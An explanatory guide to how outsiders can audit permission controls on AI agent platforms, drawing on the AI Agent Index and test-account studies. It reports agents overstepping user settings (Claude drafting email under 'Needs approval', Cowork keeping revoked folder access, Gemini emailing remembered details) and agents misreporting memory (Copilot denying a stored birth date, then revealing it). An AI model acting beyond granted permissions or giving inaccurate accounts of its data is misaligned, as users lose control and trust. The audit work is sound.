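# How outsiders can audit the governance of deployed AI agent platforms

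## What is there to audit, and what can an outsider see?

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a language model, that acts on a person's behalf instead of only answering questions. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) describes a system as having more agency the more it acts directly in the world and pursues long-term goals, and the less people intervene or tell it how to proceed. Agents act through tools, which are outside systems such as a web browser, a file store or a mailbox. An agent platform is a product people use to run agents. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT are examples, since both can do things in a user's other accounts.

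Platforms govern their agents with permissions, which are rules that allow an action, block it or require approval for it. A default is the setting that applies when the user has changed nothing. An outside auditor, such as a researcher or journalist with no access to the company's systems, wants to know what these rules are and whether the software follows them.

An assistant connected to a user's email, for example, may read, draft, send and delete messages. A bad draft does no harm until it is sent, but nobody can reliably recall a sent message. Before any of these actions, the platform can show an approval prompt, where a person allows or refuses the action, or leave the decision to an automatic reviewer, a model that decides in the user's place. Claude's browser extension has both. According to Anthropic's *Claude for Chrome permissions guide*, a user can approve each action by hand,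 let the reviewer block whatever it judges unsafe, or skip the checks altogether.

### Rule, default, setting, effect

"Does the assistant ask before it sends an email?" sounds like one question. It has at least four answers, and they need not agree.

The documented rule is what the company has published about the product's behaviour. Anthropic's help article *Use Google Workspace connectors* says that Claude can send, reply to and forward Gmail messages, but that "by default, outside Auto mode" it needs the user's approval each time. In Auto mode an automatic reviewer decides, and Anthropic warns that the reviewer can miss risky actions. Another official Anthropic page describes the same Gmail connector as read-only, unable to create, send or modify email. Presumably one page is out of date, but nobody can tell which from reading them. An earlier version of the help article promised approval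 by default and made no exception for Auto mode.

The shipped default is what a new user gets. Engadget's *How to let Claude send emails for you* lists the defaults in the Gmail menu as "Always allow" for tools that only read and "Needs approval" for those that write or delete. The mode of the whole session takes precedence over these individual settings. An October 22 update to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that Auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans from the following week. The help article says that Claude asks for approval by default outside Auto mode, but Auto mode is now itself the default for many people. A new subscriber who reads only that approval is required "by default" will expect to approve every email, but may never be asked to if they leave the settings unchanged.

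Some products have no single default. In Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, the starting mode depends on the software version, the operating system and how the user launches the program, and Anthropic can also switch Auto mode off from its own servers. A note that "the default is Auto" is therefore incomplete. The useful unit is an observation record, which stores one dated finding with the product version, account type, settings, steps taken and raw evidence.

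The user setting is the permission that a user or administrator has chosen. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists up to four choices: always ask, allow reading, allow low-risk actions, or allow everything. Two mailboxes connected to the same ChatGPT account can have different settings. For the most part, only the company can count these choices. Some figures Anthropic has published for Claude Code suggest that people choose settings that are far from cautious, since a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. But programmers are an unusual group, and these figures don't apply to people who connect an inbox.

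The effective permission is what the agent can do once all settings, policies and checks apply. It can be narrower than the user setting because parties other than the platform can also limit the agent. When a user connects a Gmail account, for example, Google grants the assistant "scopes", each covering a set of operations. Notebookcheck reports that ChatGPT requests the `gmail.modify` scope. According to Google, this scope covers reading, composing and sending mail, but not immediate permanent deletion that bypasses the trash. Even if a user allowed everything in ChatGPT's menu, the assistant couldn't immediately and permanently delete a message through that connection.

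For drafts, the mismatch is reversed. Google's list has no scope for drafts alone, and the scope for managing drafts also covers sending. An assistant whose menu permits only drafts therefore has access to send email too, and only the platform's own software prevents it from doing so.

For a company account, OpenAI's layers amount to a chain of conditions, roughly like this:

*action runs = Google scope granted AND action enabled by the workspace AND (standing permission OR a person approves OR the reviewer approves) AND no safety check blocks it*

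If one link fails, the action fails. OpenAI's *Google app for ChatGPT data controls FAQ* describes a case in which an administrator enables an action in ChatGPT but the scope has not been approved on Google's side, so the user gets an error.

An agent's effective permissions can also be wider than its settings. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, found that Claude created an email draft without asking, although they had set that action to "Needs approval". Conversely, Claude Code's Auto mode ignores any user rule broad enough to let arbitrary code run but leaves the rule in the settings file, so someone who read only the file would conclude that the agent has a permission it lacks.

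### Whether, how often, and as promised?

Auditors ask three kinds of question about any of this, and each demands different evidence.

The easiest question to settle is whether a behaviour exists, at least when the answer is yes. If an assistant sends even one email without a prompt when the setting requires a prompt, a good record of that email is enough to show that the behaviour exists. A series of emails that were each sent with a prompt doesn't prove that the behaviour never occurs.

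To say how common a setting or behaviour is, an auditor needs its prevalence, which is the share of users, accounts or installations in a defined population that have it. The figure depends heavily on the population counted. Anthropic reports that 25% of sessions start in bypass mode, and that 62% of Claude Code users have at some time either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer. These figures don't conflict, because the first counts sessions, the second counts people who have ever done either of two things, and a heavy user starts many sessions. An outsider can't work out either figure from fifty screenshots collected from an online forum.

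*Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) argues that one person's trial and error on a personalised website may expose some harms but gives little evidence of what the system does across its whole range of users.

To check whether a platform behaves as the company says it does, an auditor needs a documented rule as well as an observation. Suppose Claude, in Auto mode, sends an email with no prompt. That fits the current help article, but it breaks the rule in the article's earlier version and contradicts the read-only page. Because the verdict depends on which text the auditor uses, the auditor has to save the text along with the event. Even when the behaviour matches the text exactly, the rule itself can be reckless.

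### Five ways to audit an algorithm

Social scientists have long used outside audits. In the 1970s, economists at the US housing department ran field experiments to detect racial discrimination by landlords. In a common later version, researchers send employers equivalent job applications under names that suggest different races and compare the replies. Sandvig and colleagues adapted the idea to internet platforms and set out five audit designs.

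In a code audit, the researcher reads the algorithm. A precedent dates from 1984, when US regulators required airline reservation systems to disclose their ranking criteria, and the weight of each, to anyone who asked. American Airlines had used its system, SABRE, to push its own flights up the list. Sandvig and colleagues doubted that such disclosure would work for modern platforms, because companies guard their code, publication would help spammers, and a complicated algorithm fed with personal data is hard to predict from its code. Part of the code that ranks posts on the discussion site Reddit was public, yet expert programmers openly disagreed about what it did.

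A noninvasive user audit is essentially a survey in which researchers ask people what they encounter on a platform or have them share it. It does not disturb the platform, but it relies on fallible human memory and needs a varied sample. Researchers can also learn little about causes because they do not manipulate anything.

In a scraping audit, the auditor sends a platform repeated automated requests and records the responses. A journalist at *The Atlantic* counted 76,897 film micro-genres on Netflix this way. The method suits information that is already public, but it involves no experiment.

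In a sock-puppet audit, researchers operate test accounts built to resemble users and record what the platform does, so they can change one attribute while holding the others constant. The method relies on deception, which carries legal risk. A safe harbour, which is a promise not to take legal action or enforce terms against research that meets stated conditions, can reduce that risk. *Tackling the Algorithmic Control Crisis* (Bodo, Helberger and colleagues, 2017) also argues that without a benchmark from real people, researchers can't know whether results from artificial accounts hold for real users.

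The crowdsourced audit uses people instead of programs, either paid or volunteer. Sandvig and colleagues thought it the most promising of the five. Bodo and colleagues use the term for observing real users with the profiles and histories they already have, and note that the researcher loses control over the conditions. In the broad sense, a crowdsourced audit collects settings, logs or reports from many real users, whether or not anyone has given them a task. This also covers much of the user survey.

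None of the five consists of reading what the company has published. Sandvig and colleagues deliberately left out surveys of the platforms themselves, reasonably, because a company that has done something wrong won't volunteer that information. This leaves a gap for agent permissions, where the company's statement is one half of the comparison. A documentation-based audit fills the gap by systematically coding what a company has published about its product, as the 2025 AI Agent Index does for a range of agents.

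### When the system acts

Most of this tradition developed around systems that rank or recommend. *Auditing Algorithms* (Metaxa, Park et al., 2021) still described the difficulty as studying curated content that is "dynamic and ephemeral". That content is hard to study, but the auditor can see it on a screen, as a list of results or a recommended video.

Much of what matters about an agent happens where outsiders can't see it. Chan and colleagues observe that the company operating an agent generally has access to all its outputs, while the provider of a tool sees only those that involve its own service. In the email example, the platform can hold the user's request, the reviewer's decision and the instruction to send. Google receives the instruction but can't see the conversation behind it. An auditor with a test mailbox can see the chat window and the mailbox, which is enough to establish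 whether a prompt appeared and whether a message was sent. The auditor can't see the reviewer's decision unless the interface reveals it or the company grants inside access.

This makes a missing prompt hard to interpret. A standing permission may have covered the action, or the automatic reviewer may have approved it. The agent may never have tried to send anything, or it may have tried and failed without a prompt, since OpenAI notes that ChatGPT may deny some requests outright instead of asking. The auditor therefore has to give the agent a task that requires sending a message, check the mailbox, and count attempts rather than conversations.

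Testing an agent also has side effects that a search query does not, because a test email lands in somebody's inbox and a test deletion destroys data. Researchers need recipients they control and messages they don't need to keep. The resulting evidence is better than a ranking usually gives, because a sent message has a time, a recipient and a copy in the recipient's inbox.

Permissions are also easier to read than rankings, which makes a code audit more useful for them. A person can immediately understand a rule like "Ask before sending", and platforms often keep such rules in a configuration file, which states an agent's settings, including the tools and commands it may use without asking. This advantage is limited to fixed rules. When an automatic reviewer makes the decision, the outcome depends on a model's judgement of the request and its context, so the auditor has to try different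 requests and see what happens.

### What each source can show

An auditor without inside access has four sources of evidence: the company's documents, test accounts, configuration files and code, and users. In the table, "directly" means the source contains the item itself, and "indirectly" means the auditor must infer it or rely on someone's account. For example, company documents provide only indirect evidence of effective permissions, through results the company chooses to release, such as Anthropic's report that its reviewer blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands in a study of Claude Code.

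| Source of evidence | Documented rule | Shipped default | User setting | Effective permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company documents | Directly | Indirectly, as the company describes it | Indirectly, through any usage figures the company releases | Indirectly, through any test results the company releases |
| Test accounts | Not at all | Directly, for the version and account type under test | Not at all | Directly, for the actions the auditor tried |
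| Configuration files and code | Not at all | Directly, where the company's code is public | Directly, for people who publish their files | Indirectly, since other checks may override the file |
| Users | Not at all | Indirectly, since people forget what they have changed | Directly, from screenshots or exported settings | Directly from logs, indirectly from memory |

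## What can a platform's own documents establish?

An auditor can learn from a platform's documents what the company had told the public about its agent by a certain date. This is much less than knowing what the agent does, but reviewing the documents is still useful because few buyers or regulators have time to read the help pages, terms and security papers of thirty products to find out which agents ask permission before they act.

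The academic researchers who run the AI Agent Index, a public database, read platforms' documents on outsiders' behalf. The first edition covered 67 systems as they stood at the end of 2024, according to the index's *Further Details* page. The paper on that edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), found that developers generally published ample information about what their agents could do and little about safety. The second edition, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), covers only 30 agents, as of December 31, 2025, but examines each in more depth.

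### How the researchers built the Index

A documentation-based audit starts with a rule for choosing products, because without one an auditor could easily pick the companies that will look bad. Staufer and colleagues asked three AI research tools for candidates and checked the results against existing lists, which left them with 95 products. To qualify, a product had to show agency, which in practice meant making at least three tool calls on its own and having write access to a computer. It also had to be prominent, for instance by drawing 10,000 searches or having a developer worth at least $1 billion. Finally, the public had to be able to use it for general purposes with little setup. The 30 that passed were 12 chat products, 5 browser agents and 13 enterprise platforms, on which businesses build agents to automate their work. The findings therefore describe prominent general-purpose products,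 and a small company's agent could easily be better or worse documented.

The auditors then list the fields, which are the questions they ask about every product. The Index has 45 fields per agent, or 1,350 entries in all. Its field on user approval records which actions need approval, whether one approval also applies to later actions, and whether the user can revoke it. An audit of permissions should probably make these separate fields, because a single free-text answer makes it hard to count the products that let an approval carry over.

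The auditors then save a copy of every page they rely on, because a company can rewrite a help page without changing its address. Staufer and colleagues archived all the web sources they linked.

Seven of the paper's authors turned what they read into entries, each covering certain fields across all the products. The same person therefore decided what counted as, say, a documented stop button in every product, which makes the comparisons fairer. But nobody had to understand any one product as a whole, and permissions depend heavily on how a product's settings interact. The annotators ran no experiments. Where they could, they opened accounts and looked around the interface, so some entries rest on what they saw on the screen. For open-source agents, they read the documentation but not the code.

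A second annotator reviewed all 1,350 entries. The two annotators disagreed on 37, under 3%, and settled those by discussion. This low rate is weaker evidence of reliability if the second annotator could see the first's answers, because accepting an answer is easier than producing the same one alone. A proper agreement statistic requires two people to code the same material separately. The team also had a language model, GPT-5.2, search for sources and check the entries, but its instructions included the existing annotation, so its checks were not independent. A person checked each of its suggestions.

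On December 12, 2025, the team sent the companies their draft entries and invited corrections by January 11. The Christmas and New Year holidays fell in that period and probably reduced the number of replies. About 23% of the companies replied in some form, and only 4 of 30 gave substantive comments. Tech Policy Press' *Researchers Develop an AI Agent Index to Inform Governance of Agentic Systems* reported a 36% response rate for the first edition. Staufer and colleagues attribute the drop to the academic groups in the earlier list, which had been more willing to answer. A company's silence doesn't confirm that its entry is correct, since the person who received the email may never have passed it on.

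Finally, the team published the paper, a web page for each agent, the full data and a form for later corrections. Anyone who doubts an entry can follow its links to the archived sources.

### What the documents contained

The best-known result is that the annotators found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries. These entries cover 30 agents in eight fields, including guardrails, containment, evaluations and outside testing. Public information was missing for 66% of entries for enterprise platforms, 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat products. Claude Code was the only product with information in all eight fields, while Manus and Moonshot AI's agent each had it in one.

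People will often want to quote that result about agent permissions, but the eight fields don't include approval prompts or stop buttons, which the Index lists under "autonomy and control". The overall count of missing entries, 227 of 1,350, is even less informative about governance. The published list reaches 45 fields only by counting the four measures that decided whether a product qualified, and it also includes the product's name and website, which almost every company publishes.

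The findings that bear most directly on permissions are these:

| Subject | Finding by Staufer and colleagues | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Developer tools that ask before sensitive operations, such as editing files or running commands | 3 of 30 |
| Approval | Browser agents that ask only before high-risk steps, such as logging in or paying | 4 of 30 |
| Approval | Enterprise platforms whose deployed agents can run on a trigger, with no person involved during the task | 6 of 30 |
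| Oversight | A "watch mode" for following critical actions live | 5 of 30 |
| Stopping | A documented way to pause or stop the agent | 20 of 30 |
| Stopping | No documented way to stop an agent that runs autonomously | 4 of 30 |
| Containment | A documented sandbox or virtual machine, which isolates the agent from other systems | 9 of 30 |
| Disclosure | No documented default for telling people that they are dealing with an AI | 21 of 30 |

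Subtracting these numbers from 30 gives wrong answers. The 23 products outside the first two rows may also ask for approval. HubSpot's agent builder, which is neither a developer tool nor a browser agent, does so by default. The rows on stopping add up to 24, so six products are in neither group.

Safeguards differ clearly between types of product, though. Someone using a developer tool is there to answer a prompt, but enterprise agents often start when an email arrives or a database changes. On some enterprise platforms, an administrator can only stop all agents at once or withdraw the deployment. Most of the documented sandboxes belong to developer tools and browser agents, while 7 of the 13 enterprise platforms describe optional guardrails but no sandbox. Enterprise platforms also generally leave it to the business that deploys an agent to tell people that it is an AI.

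Even a simple count can depend on a definition. Staufer and colleagues report that four products have a system card, a document on safety and testing, that deals specifically with the agent, but elsewhere in the same paper they report only two. Claude Code is among the four, but its entry cites the card for the underlying model, Opus 4.5. That card has a section on misuse of agents. Whether such a section counts as a card for the agent is a judgement call, so auditors should set a rule in their coding guide before counting begins.

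### "None found" and "none"

The annotators used "None" when they had confirmed that something, such as a stop button, didn't exist, and "None found" when they had looked for public information about it and found none. The email to the companies explained what "None found" meant.

How much a failed search tells us depends on how likely the search was to succeed. Let *p* be the share of products that have some control, and *d* the chance that annotators find it documented when it exists. Then, assuming they never report a control that isn't there:

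*probability that the control exists, given "None found" = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]*

In a hypothetical case where half of all products have a stop button and annotators find nine in ten of those, a "None found" lowers the probability that a product has one from 50% to about 9%. If annotators find only four in ten, the probability is still about 38%. Companies have good reason to advertise a stop button, so failing to find one is fairly strong evidence that the product lacks it. Failing to find internal safety test results is weaker evidence that no tests were run, since a company may run them and not publish the results.

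In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer and colleagues mostly distinguish between practices that are absent and practices that are undocumented. They note, for instance, that Chinese companies may comply with standards without documenting it publicly. But they also write that most agents "do not disclose their AI nature" by default, when they found only that 21 of 30 have no *documented* default. Some of those 21 may well disclose that they are AI. The legend of the index's field map also uses a single colour for "None" and "None found".

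A third code, "Not applicable", is for fields that are irrelevant to a product. The AI Agent Index's annotators used it for user approval in the entry on *Comet*, Perplexity's browser agent. This seems like a mistake, because Perplexity advertises Comet for ordering groceries and managing inboxes, where approval matters. In the same entry, the annotators explain that they hadn't run into a situation in which Comet asked for approval. Their informal use of Comet can't support the paper's firmer statement that it "proceeds autonomously once initiated". "None found", with a note on what the annotators had tried, would have been more accurate.

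### When a company disagrees

The AI Agent Index doesn't show which entries companies disputed or why, because its team promised confidentiality. Its entry on IBM's enterprise platform, *watsonx Orchestrate*, is a good example of what a company would have to prove to dispute one. For approval requirements, the annotators wrote "None found" and added that a user might be able to build a tool for this. They also wrote that there didn't seem to be an option to stop a running agent, and the paper lists watsonx among the four products without a documented way to do so.

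If IBM could point to a public page from 2025 that explains how to stop a running agent, the entry would be wrong and the team would have to change it. But seven specialists, their reviewers and a language model would have missed that page, so an ordinary customer might miss it too. If the explanation is behind a customer login, the product has the control, but it is still true that the control isn't publicly documented. If IBM added a control in 2026, the entry would be out of date but not wrong about 2025.

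IBM's *Now GA* announces monitoring for agents in watsonx Orchestrate, which IBM says gives builders visibility into live agents. This is a real oversight feature, but it doesn't address either point in the entry. Being able to watch an agent doesn't mean being able to stop it, and neither means that the agent waits for permission. The annotators did credit watsonx with visibility, recording that users could see the agent's reasoning and actions and assuming that usage monitoring was available.

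Perplexity has publicly defended a different practice that the Index covers. Website owners use a file called robots.txt to tell automated visitors which pages to avoid. Perplexity argues that these restrictions shouldn't apply to an assistant fetching a page for a user, because it works "just like a human assistant". Perplexity therefore accepts that such agents ignore the file and disputes whether they should obey it, so its defense is compatible with the Index's description.

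### Defaults and the most capable version

For platforms where customers build their own agents, the annotators coded the most capable version a customer could readily configure. This makes sense for someone worried about what a product allows, but the resulting codes are a poor guide to what a new customer gets.

The Index rates autonomy on a five-level scale, from L1, where the user directs the agent, to L5, where the user can only watch. It rates Claude Code L1 to L4, with the upper end applying when the user has turned on automatic approval. By default, Claude Code could only read files until the user approved something more, so someone who looked only at the autonomy rating would think the default setting gave it far more freedom than it did. The annotators were told to note default options, so this information is often available, but in a separate field.

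The same problem affects the claim that deployed enterprise agents "often" operate at L3 to L5. The documents can show that six platforms allow agents to run on triggers without a person, but not how often customers build them that way.

A platform can require approval for agents' actions by default and still not require it in the cases that matter most, as HubSpot Breeze shows. HubSpot sells software for managing customer records, and Breeze lets users build agents that work on those records. According to Staufer and colleagues, the person creating an agent decides whether its actions need approval, and by default they do. That person can also attach the agent to a trigger, such as a change in a customer's record, which can start the agent in the background without approval.

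"Breeze requires approval by default" is true of the setting someone sees while building the agent, but may be false of the same agent a week later if it is then running automatically. Automated use can also involve many more actions, since HubSpot allows up to 1,000 automated runs a day. A coder with a single box for "approval by default" can correctly enter "yes" without recording this difference. Separate entries for agents started by a person and agents started by a trigger would record it.

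HubSpot has since changed the controls. Rework's *Before You Turn on HubSpot's Breeze Agents* (2026) reports that HubSpot's March 2026 release included approval controls for tools that work on customer records. HubSpot's *Use assistants and agents in Breeze studio*, a help page last updated in April, describes a switch called "Review before running this tool". When it is on, workflows also need approval before they update customer records. The instructions tell users to turn the switch on, which suggests it is off by default, but the page doesn't state the default. Someone with a test account could check this in a few minutes.

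### Documents change, and so do audits

The archived copy matters because a page can change while its title stays the same. Another HubSpot help page, *Run agents using workflows*, carried a beta label on March 24, 2026. By September 10, HubSpot had removed the label and added that customers need credits, the company's usage currency. The Index's entry for Claude Code is outdated in a more important way, because it predates Auto mode becoming the default for many users.

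An auditor can track such changes by saving the same pages at regular intervals, comparing the texts and classifying each difference. Most differences will be trivial. The auditor has to distinguish new rules from clearer descriptions of old ones, and the wording alone may not be enough to tell them apart. The date of an edit is also weak evidence of when the product changed, since companies update help pages before, during and after a release.

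The AI Agent Index isn't yet suited to measuring change. In mid-2026 its website still presented the 2025 edition. That edition kept only 9 fields unaltered from the previous one, according to its *Further Details* page, and replaced a broad list of 67 systems with a narrow one of 30. Any difference in the share of missing safety information could therefore come from the companies, the questions or the choice of products. A fair comparison would follow the products that appear in both editions and use only the unchanged fields.

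Figures for the 2025 edition have also changed. The University of Cambridge's February 20, 2026 announcement, *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, listed 198 entries without public information, while the current paper lists 227. Browser agents had the most missing safety information in the announcement, at 64%, just ahead of enterprise platforms at 63%, but enterprise platforms have the most in the current paper. The number of agents with known security incidents or concerns rose from five in the announcement to eight in the paper.

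Both versions describe the same day, December 31, 2025, so nothing companies published or deleted afterwards can explain the difference. It must come from the researchers' revisions to the entries or to how they counted them. Revisions are a good sign in a project that invites corrections, but anyone who cites the Index needs to give the version as well as the year.

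## What can researchers learn by running test accounts?

The simplest use of a sock-puppet audit is to check a default setting. For example, anyone with a new account can see whether HubSpot's "Review before running this tool" switch starts on or off. Testing whether the switch controls the agent takes more work, because the auditor has to give the agent tasks and then check what happened to the mailbox or the files.

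Many agent products share the same few controls. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, looked at 21 agent systems in production as of April 2026. They found that 14 let people specify a policy for the agent, 15 ask for approval while it runs, and 16 let people configure what it can reach. Each control is missing from five to seven of the systems, so an auditor can't run an identical test on every product.

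### The procedure

The auditor starts with a new account in a clean environment, such as a private browser window or a virtual machine, so that old cookies and settings can't affect the result. The auditor then records every permission menu before doing anything else, because a used account doesn't reliably show what a new customer gets. Some menus appear only after the user connects a service, such as a mailbox, so the auditor should record the defaults again after connecting it.

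The mailbox and folders should contain only dummy data, and anything the agent sends should go to a second mailbox that the auditor controls. It also helps to plant details that exist nowhere else. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026), an audit of what commercial agents remember about their users, gave each invented user rare but plausible personal details. An agent that later repeated one of these details had almost certainly learned it from that account and not from general knowledge. An auditor checking permissions can put a made-up invoice number in one file. If the number later appears in an email, the agent must have read the file.

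Next, the auditor gives the agent fixed tasks, worded the same way each time. For a mailbox, four are enough to start with: find a message, draft a reply, send it and delete the original. The wording matters because an instruction can look like consent. "Send Anna the invoice" explicitly requests the action that needs approval, while "Deal with Anna's message" leaves the agent to decide whether to send something. A platform could reasonably skip the approval prompt in the first case and show it in the second, so the tasks should include both kinds of instruction.

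The auditor then changes one setting at a time and repeats the tasks in a fresh session. The most permissive setting serves as a control. If the agent can't delete a message under "Always allow", its failure to delete one under "Blocked" isn't evidence that the block works.

Finally, the auditor revokes the agent's access, checks whether the menus show the change, and asks the agent to do the same tasks again. The test should cover both open and new sessions, and it may need a delay. Jarin and colleagues waited 48 hours after deleting an agent's memories because some companies warn that deletions take time. Any surprising result should be repeated in a new session, and the number of repeats needed depends on the claim.

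### How big the test gets

Results may also depend on the kind of account. Suppose an auditor suspects that permissions vary by subscription (free, individual or team), region (United States or European Union) and device (web, desktop or phone). That makes 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 combinations. Testing four tasks under three settings takes 12 runs per combination, or 216 in total. Doing every run three times brings the total to 648, which takes 108 hours at ten minutes a run, for one platform and one connected mailbox.

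A cheaper design starts from one baseline, such as a free American account on the web, and changes one feature at a time. It needs six cells: the baseline, two other subscriptions, one other region and two other devices. It would miss a default that applies only to, say, European team accounts on phones, but that is probably acceptable for a first audit. The auditor could use some of the savings to add a second account to each cell. With only one account per cell, a difference between the free and paid cells might come from the individual accounts rather than the subscription.

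FORGETMENOT gives an idea of how much time and work this takes. Jarin and colleagues tested five agents with two invented users, two ways of giving the agent information and three memory settings. They ran each of the 60 combinations three times. Running the roughly 3,800 sessions took about 400 hours, spread over June and July 2026 because the platforms limit usage. A program typed the prompts and saved the replies, but the researchers had to log in and solve the CAPTCHAs by hand.

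The study began with nine agents but had to drop some of them. Meta AI and Perplexity removed their long-term memory features while it was under way, Mistral's free accounts allowed only about 25 messages a day, and Grok's bot detection prevented reliable automation. Which platforms end up in an audit like this depends partly on whether their defences block automated testing, and there is no particular reason to think the excluded platforms behave the same way as the rest.

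### Five agents under test

Michael and Roesner applied much of this procedure to permissions. In late May and early June 2026, they tested five agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, using test accounts they had created. They gave the chatbots access to an experimental Gmail account and the desktop agents access to a local folder. They then asked each agent to perform tasks it should have been able to do, repeated the tasks under each available setting, and tried again after revoking access.

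| Agent | What the user could control | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Claude (chat) | Each tool: "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" | It created an email draft without asking under "Needs approval" |
| Claude Cowork (desktop) | Access to a folder | Old sessions kept the access, and the app had no way to revoke it |
| ChatGPT (chat) | Approval of each action | It asked every time, with no way to approve in advance |
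| ChatGPT agent mode (remote browser) | No permission settings | It accessed Gmail without the permission that chat mode required |
| Codex (desktop) | An automatic reviewer, off by default | The reviewer covered every tool in the session or none |

The Claude finding has the best evidence. The researchers checked the browser console, a log for web developers, and found that Claude's request to create the draft was marked as requiring no approval. They repeated the test in fresh sessions and got the same result at least three times across June and July. They reported it to Anthropic on July 2.

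Michael and Roesner conclude that an automatic reviewer had approved the draft without notifying the user. This is less certain, because the marker shows only that the software didn't require approval, and a fixed rule exempting drafts could have produced the same marker. When the researchers asked Claude why it hadn't checked with them, it said it had inferred permission from their prompt, but a language model's explanation of its own behaviour is poor evidence of how the software around it works.

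Whatever the mechanism, a user who wanted to approve every draft had no way to do so, because the only other settings were to always allow drafts or to block them entirely. An unrequested draft does little harm, though, and the finding doesn't show that Claude would also *send* an email without asking under the same setting.

The Cowork finding may be more worrying, because the access could include deleting files. A new session started without the folder access that the user had granted to an earlier one. But the earlier session stayed in the app's history and still had that access if the user reopened it, contrary to what the app's warning suggested. As far as the researchers could tell, the only permanent remedies were the operating system's controls, where these existed, or uninstalling the app. An auditor who tested revocation only in new sessions would have missed the remaining access.

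In ChatGPT's agent mode, the agent works in a remote browser, and the researchers found no way to set the agent's permissions or to approve or deny its actions. Whether ChatGPT needed permission to open someone's Gmail therefore depended on which mode the person was using, and a record that names only "ChatGPT" would omit that.

Michael and Roesner found no way to approve actions in advance in ChatGPT's chat mode, but this may already be out of date. OpenAI's help page on app permissions lists settings that let some or all actions run without asking the user. Either OpenAI has changed the product or the researchers' test accounts didn't have those settings. They also found that ChatGPT could be stricter than its settings. It refused to send an email imitating a prompt injection, which is text written to hijack an agent, and cited "OpenAI's safety checks".

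Michael and Roesner write that they repeated their significant and unexpected results, but they say how many times only for the email draft. All five products are closed-source, so the researchers couldn't inspect their internal rules. Claude was the only one whose tool requests they could read in a log. For the other four, they relied on what appeared on the screen and what happened to the mail and files.

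Zhang and Wang's survey of 18 web agents, *Towards Human-Centered Agent Authorization* (2026), suggests that these problems extend beyond two companies. According to Michael and Roesner, the survey found permission choices that were too coarse, and options for revoking access that were deceptive or missing. It also found a gap between what users authorise in the interface (the user setting) and the broader authorisation that takes effect in the system (the effective permission).

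### Checking whether deletion works

Revocation is harder to test for memory, since the auditor can't check the company's servers for leftover data. Jarin and colleagues instead planted details in ordinary conversations about other tasks with ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion app Replika. They later asked for those details in new sessions and compared what each agent could recall with the memories it displayed to the user.

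On average, the displayed memories contained about 20% less than the agents had stored. After the researchers deleted both the chat history and the saved memories, all five agents still disclosed some of the details, including some about health and self-harm. Deletion reduced the leakage substantially, but not as completely as a user would expect from the word "delete".

In one test, Copilot denied having stored the user's birth date when the researchers asked for it directly, but revealed it in response to a more manipulative prompt. A correct answer is strong evidence that the platform has kept a planted detail, because the agent could hardly have guessed it. A denial is weak evidence of deletion, and an audit that stopped at the direct question would have wrongly recorded the birth date as deleted.

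Jarin and colleagues also tested whether remembered details could leave the platform. They gave Gemini an email tool and counted a leak whenever a message to an outside recipient contained a planted detail that hadn't come up in the current session. This happened in 31.9% of cases. They tested only Gemini because the other four agents wouldn't complete such tasks on their own. They call the test a proof of concept, and they designed the prompts to draw the details out, so the figure doesn't estimate how often this happens to ordinary users. Still, the result shows why auditors should test permissions in combination. A user who lets an agent remember things and send email may not have agreed to let it email what it remembers.

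There were too many replies to read by hand, tens of thousands in all, so a language model, GPT-4.1, judged whether each one contained the planted detail. It was right on 99% of a set of 500 replies that two people had labelled independently. That is reassuring, but checking whether a reply contains a known birth date is much easier than deciding whether an agent should have asked permission.

### Comparing behaviour with a privacy policy

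A privacy policy is also a documented rule, and in principle a program can compare an agent's behaviour with it continuously. Zheng, Chen and Hu, in *AudAgent*, built a tool to do this. Several language models first read the policy and vote on what it permits. The tool turns the result into entries with five parts: a type of data, the conditions for collecting it, the purpose of using it, who may receive it and how long the company may keep it. While the agent runs, a program on the user's computer looks for sensitive data in everything that passes between the user, the agent and outside tools. The test of compliance is then:

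*policy permits (data, collection condition, purpose, recipient, retention period)*

Suppose a user asks the agent to look up a friend and save the friend's details as a contact, and the agent passes the friend's email address to a web search tool. The program recognises the email address, classes it as contact information, and checks whether the policy allows the agent to disclose contact information to that kind of recipient.

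Zheng and colleagues found that many privacy policies have no explicit safeguards for highly sensitive data such as US Social Security numbers. Many agents, including some powered by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, didn't refuse to process these numbers through third-party tools. These findings mainly show that the policies are weak. If a policy doesn't mention Social Security numbers, an agent that passes one on may be reckless without breaking any rule its developer has published.

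Researchers can learn little about the companies' own apps from these results. Zheng and colleagues tested agents built with frameworks such as Microsoft's AutoGen, in which the software that directs the agent runs on the user's computer. This lets the monitor sit between the agent and its tools. An outsider can't put a monitor there when a platform directs the agent from its own servers. An agent "powered by Claude" is also a different product from Anthropic's Claude app, with the same model but different permissions. Even where the monitor works, it can show that data went to a third party but not how long the third party kept it.

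### Watching from the website

An auditor who can't monitor the platform's servers can still run a website that the agent visits. The site records each page the agent requests and each button it presses, regardless of what the platform's interface shows the user. If the auditor also owns the test account, they can see whether an approval prompt appeared there and check the site's records to see whether the agent went ahead.

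In *Invisible Consent*, Saito, Kataiwa and colleagues (2026) used mock websites to study how browser agents handle cookie dialogs, which ask visitors whether a site may track them. They worry that an agent may answer the dialog without the user knowing there was a decision to make. The website then receives a signal of consent that no person gave. An auditor could miss this by checking only a platform's permission menu, because a menu with entries for email and files may have none for agreeing to tracking.

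The same method would work for purchases. An auditor could build a shop with a fake checkout, give each test run its own web address to tell the visits apart, and ask the agent to find a cheap lamp. If the agent presses "Buy" without the user seeing a confirmation prompt, the auditor has time-stamped records of it from both the shop and the test account.

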